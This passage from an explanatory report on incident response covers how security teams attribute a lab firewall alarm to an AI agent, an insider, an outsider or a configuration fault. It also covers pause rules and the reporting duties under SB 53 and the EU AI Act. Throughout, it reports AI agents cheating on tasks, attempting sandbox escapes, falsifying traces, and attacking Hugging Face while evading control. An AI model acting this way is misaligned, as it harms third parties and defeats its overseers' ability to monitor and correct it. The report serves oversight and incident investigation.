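Heuer's sixth step, checking how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, is also worth doing here. The address may belong to a public tunnelling service, which criminals and programmers both use. If the chance that an unprompted agent would contact it is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of the agent explanation rises from 34 to 76 per cent in the calculation with five causes, and that of the combination falls to 17 per cent. A phone call to find out who runs the address could be more useful than another day of reading logs.

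### Where the priors could come from

Published incident counts are a poor source of priors. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 2 from companies that shared them anonymously, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI may only reflect how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR also chose the cases that seemed most interesting and left out most of the cheating it found, which included more than 100 solutions.

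The collection is more useful for judging what evidence an agent would leave. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so an agent's misconduct would normally show in its trace. The falsified traces at OpenAI in July are a reason to rely less on that inference now.

Two published rates of AI misbehaviour do not apply to ordinary runs. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs in which it could not solve the task any other way.

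Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The rate depends on the number of test runs, and the companies perform hundreds of thousands or more. For example, 30,000 episodes would be a rate of 5 per cent in 600,000 runs, but 0.5 per cent in 6 million. The episodes also include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour.

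For a prior, the team needs to know how often an agent is behind this kind of alarm. Even an exact rate of misbehaviour would not give it that, because some misbehaviour, such as copying an answer from a project's edit history, never triggers a firewall alarm. The best source is probably the team's own closed cases. If it has investigated 40 similar alarms and traced 20 to agents, 12 to configuration faults, 6 to outsiders and 2 to insiders, those shares are the priors used in the first calculation. They would still be rough. With 2 cases in 40, the true share for insiders could be anywhere from under 1 to about 17 per cent. Closed cases also preserve the team's past mistakes, so if it has wrongly blamed agents before, its record will overstate how often they are responsible.

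Better investigations would improve these records. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, so its findings would come too late for the current alarm but would help with later ones.

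### What to do before the answer is certain

Some steps make sense whatever the cause, while others help only if the team is right about it.

| Step | When it makes sense | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Always | Do this first, because the sandbox may soon disappear and the other steps can change the records |
| Cut outbound access | Always | Shared services may offer another way out |
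| Revoke credentials | Always | Copies may exist elsewhere, and an intruder may notice |
| Correct the settings | A configuration fault, alone or with another cause | Closing one gap doesn't stop a culprit who can find another |
| Halt a model's runs | An agent, whether or not somebody steered it | Other versions of the model may still be running |
| Hunt for an intruder | An outsider, alone or acting through an agent | The search must include what the agent read |
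| Restrict an employee's access | An insider | The employee may be innocent and has legal rights |

On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the compromised mirror's storage and revoked the agents' credentials, but it soon let the tests resume, and agents got back onto the internet. General steps like these give investigators time to find the cause, but they can't replace the investigation.

Halting a model completely can be hard. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down what it believed to be all the work involving the research model's family, and two days later it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint that had been getting little traffic.

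How sure does a team have to be before it takes one of the steps that depend on the cause? In the simplest case, it should act if

p > C / L

where p is the probability that the step addresses the real cause, C is the cost of the step and L is the loss it would prevent. If pausing the runs costs $20,000 and letting a rogue agent continue would cost $1 million, a probability of 2 per cent is enough.

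The team should act on the probability that each person or program is involved, found by adding up the rows that involve them. In the calculation with five causes, the agent is the immediate actor in two, which total 80 per cent, so the team should stop the agent's runs. The probability that an outsider is involved is 61 per cent, so the team should also look for an intruder. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the agent and an outsider can both be involved.

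The 3 per cent probability of an insider would also exceed a 2 per cent threshold, but it doesn't justify suspending anyone. If a dozen engineers know the password, the probability for each is about 0.3 per cent, so anyone the team suspended would almost certainly be innocent. Changing the password would stop a guilty engineer just as well, without accusing anyone. The team can also restrict who handles the evidence, since an insider may be among the responders, as Sharp was at Ubiquiti.

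If the evidence against one person becomes strong, the company should involve its lawyers, record its reasons, restrict only the access that matters and set a date for reviewing the decision. It also has to consider whether the person was reporting a danger. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to adopt rules that stop covered employees from making certain disclosures. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for this protection.

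### OpenAI's half-hour rule

OpenAI changed its procedures after the July attack. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after one of its AI monitors detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The most important change is that OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively, within a separate 30-minute limit, that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

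This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when responders traced an alarm to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue. The rule suits uncertainty because responders can pause without knowing whether an agent, an engineer or an intruder is responsible. Its weakness is that any monitor of rare events produces many false alarms. If most alarms are harmless, staff will be under pressure to find a reason to dismiss the next one before the half-hour is up.

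*AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Fortune's reporting, says that monitoring flagged the 20 September escape through the name-lookup service within 15 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the training by hand. If the half-hour limit applied to that alert, OpenAI missed it by about two hours. Its response on 19 July had taken more than twice as long.

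Other reforms should make attribution easier. OpenAI is adding sensors on host machines, which could help connect a firewall entry to a program, and decoys that no legitimate task should touch. It is also building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. A new plan will define which behaviour requires escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to pause work, restart it or tell affected outsiders. The plan could help warnings reach the leaders who need them, which did not happen in early July.

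OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the breach is harder to assess, because the company gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every run would also have caught this attack, but its alerts would be useless as evidence. The claim is also only about detection, and something else failed on 27 June.

### What a wrong attribution costs

| True cause | Blamed instead | Likely cost |
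|---|---|---|
| Agent | Outside attacker | Staff search for somebody who doesn't exist while training continues, perhaps rewarding the behaviour |
| Agent | Employee | An innocent person loses access or a job, and the agent's next run starts as usual |
| Outside attacker | Agent | Training stops for nothing, and the intruder stays |
| Insider | Agent | The thief keeps legitimate access and learns that the method works |
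| Outsider acting through an agent | Agent alone | Developers retrain the model, but the planted text remains for the next agent to read |
| Configuration fault | Anyone | The gap stays open |

The company can undo some of these errors more easily than others. If it pauses a training job by mistake, it can restart the job and lose only time and money. But it can't retrieve a stolen model, and a false accusation can do lasting damage to someone's career. That is a good argument for pausing runs on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence before acting against an employee.

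Mistakes can also involve outsiders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. That was reasonable, and it would have been right even if Hugging Face had known that no human had instigated the agent's actions. But a victim who accuses a particular group or country on thin evidence may not be able to retract the accusation.

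A company also has an interest in which explanation is accepted. A configuration fault sounds easy to repair, and blaming an outside attacker presents the company as a victim, whereas misbehaviour by its own model raises doubts about a product it hopes to sell. An engineer whose mistake caused the alarm may prefer to blame the agent. Heuer's seventh step offers some protection, because an unwelcome explanation is harder to drop quietly when the report gives a probability for every explanation. Lin likewise stresses that every attribution carries some uncertainty, which the people relying on it need to know about.

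### When the cause affects who must be told

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

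Whether an incident qualifies depends partly on who or what caused it:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changing or copying them, counts if it results in death or bodily injury, whoever does it.
- Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts. The California State Assembly summarises such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The text of the law, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a model that evades its developer's control among the possible sources.
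- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a cluster's monitoring is disabled and nobody is injured, the developer may have to report the incident when a model did it but not when an engineer did. A developer that wrongly blames an engineer could therefore fail to report without knowing it. According to Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The required items do not include a confidence level or a list of other possible causes.

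In practice, the law's thresholds have mattered more than the cause. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet them. According to Mission Local, the law also didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German wiki. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, though it had once opposed the law. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed how to sort incident reports among the open design choices. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

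From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives. Johnson (2025) writes that this may clarify how far models act without human direction, although the summary will be anonymous. Security teams could eventually use it as an outside source for their priors, but if incidents like the one at Hugging Face stay below the reporting threshold, the summary will omit most of the cases they need.

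In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines for a first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which covers a model copying its own weights out. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they start a week later if the developer first spends a week looking for a human intruder. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it is less clear how it applies to a research model that a company never meant to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Calcalist reports that the Commission has confirmed it discussed the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic.
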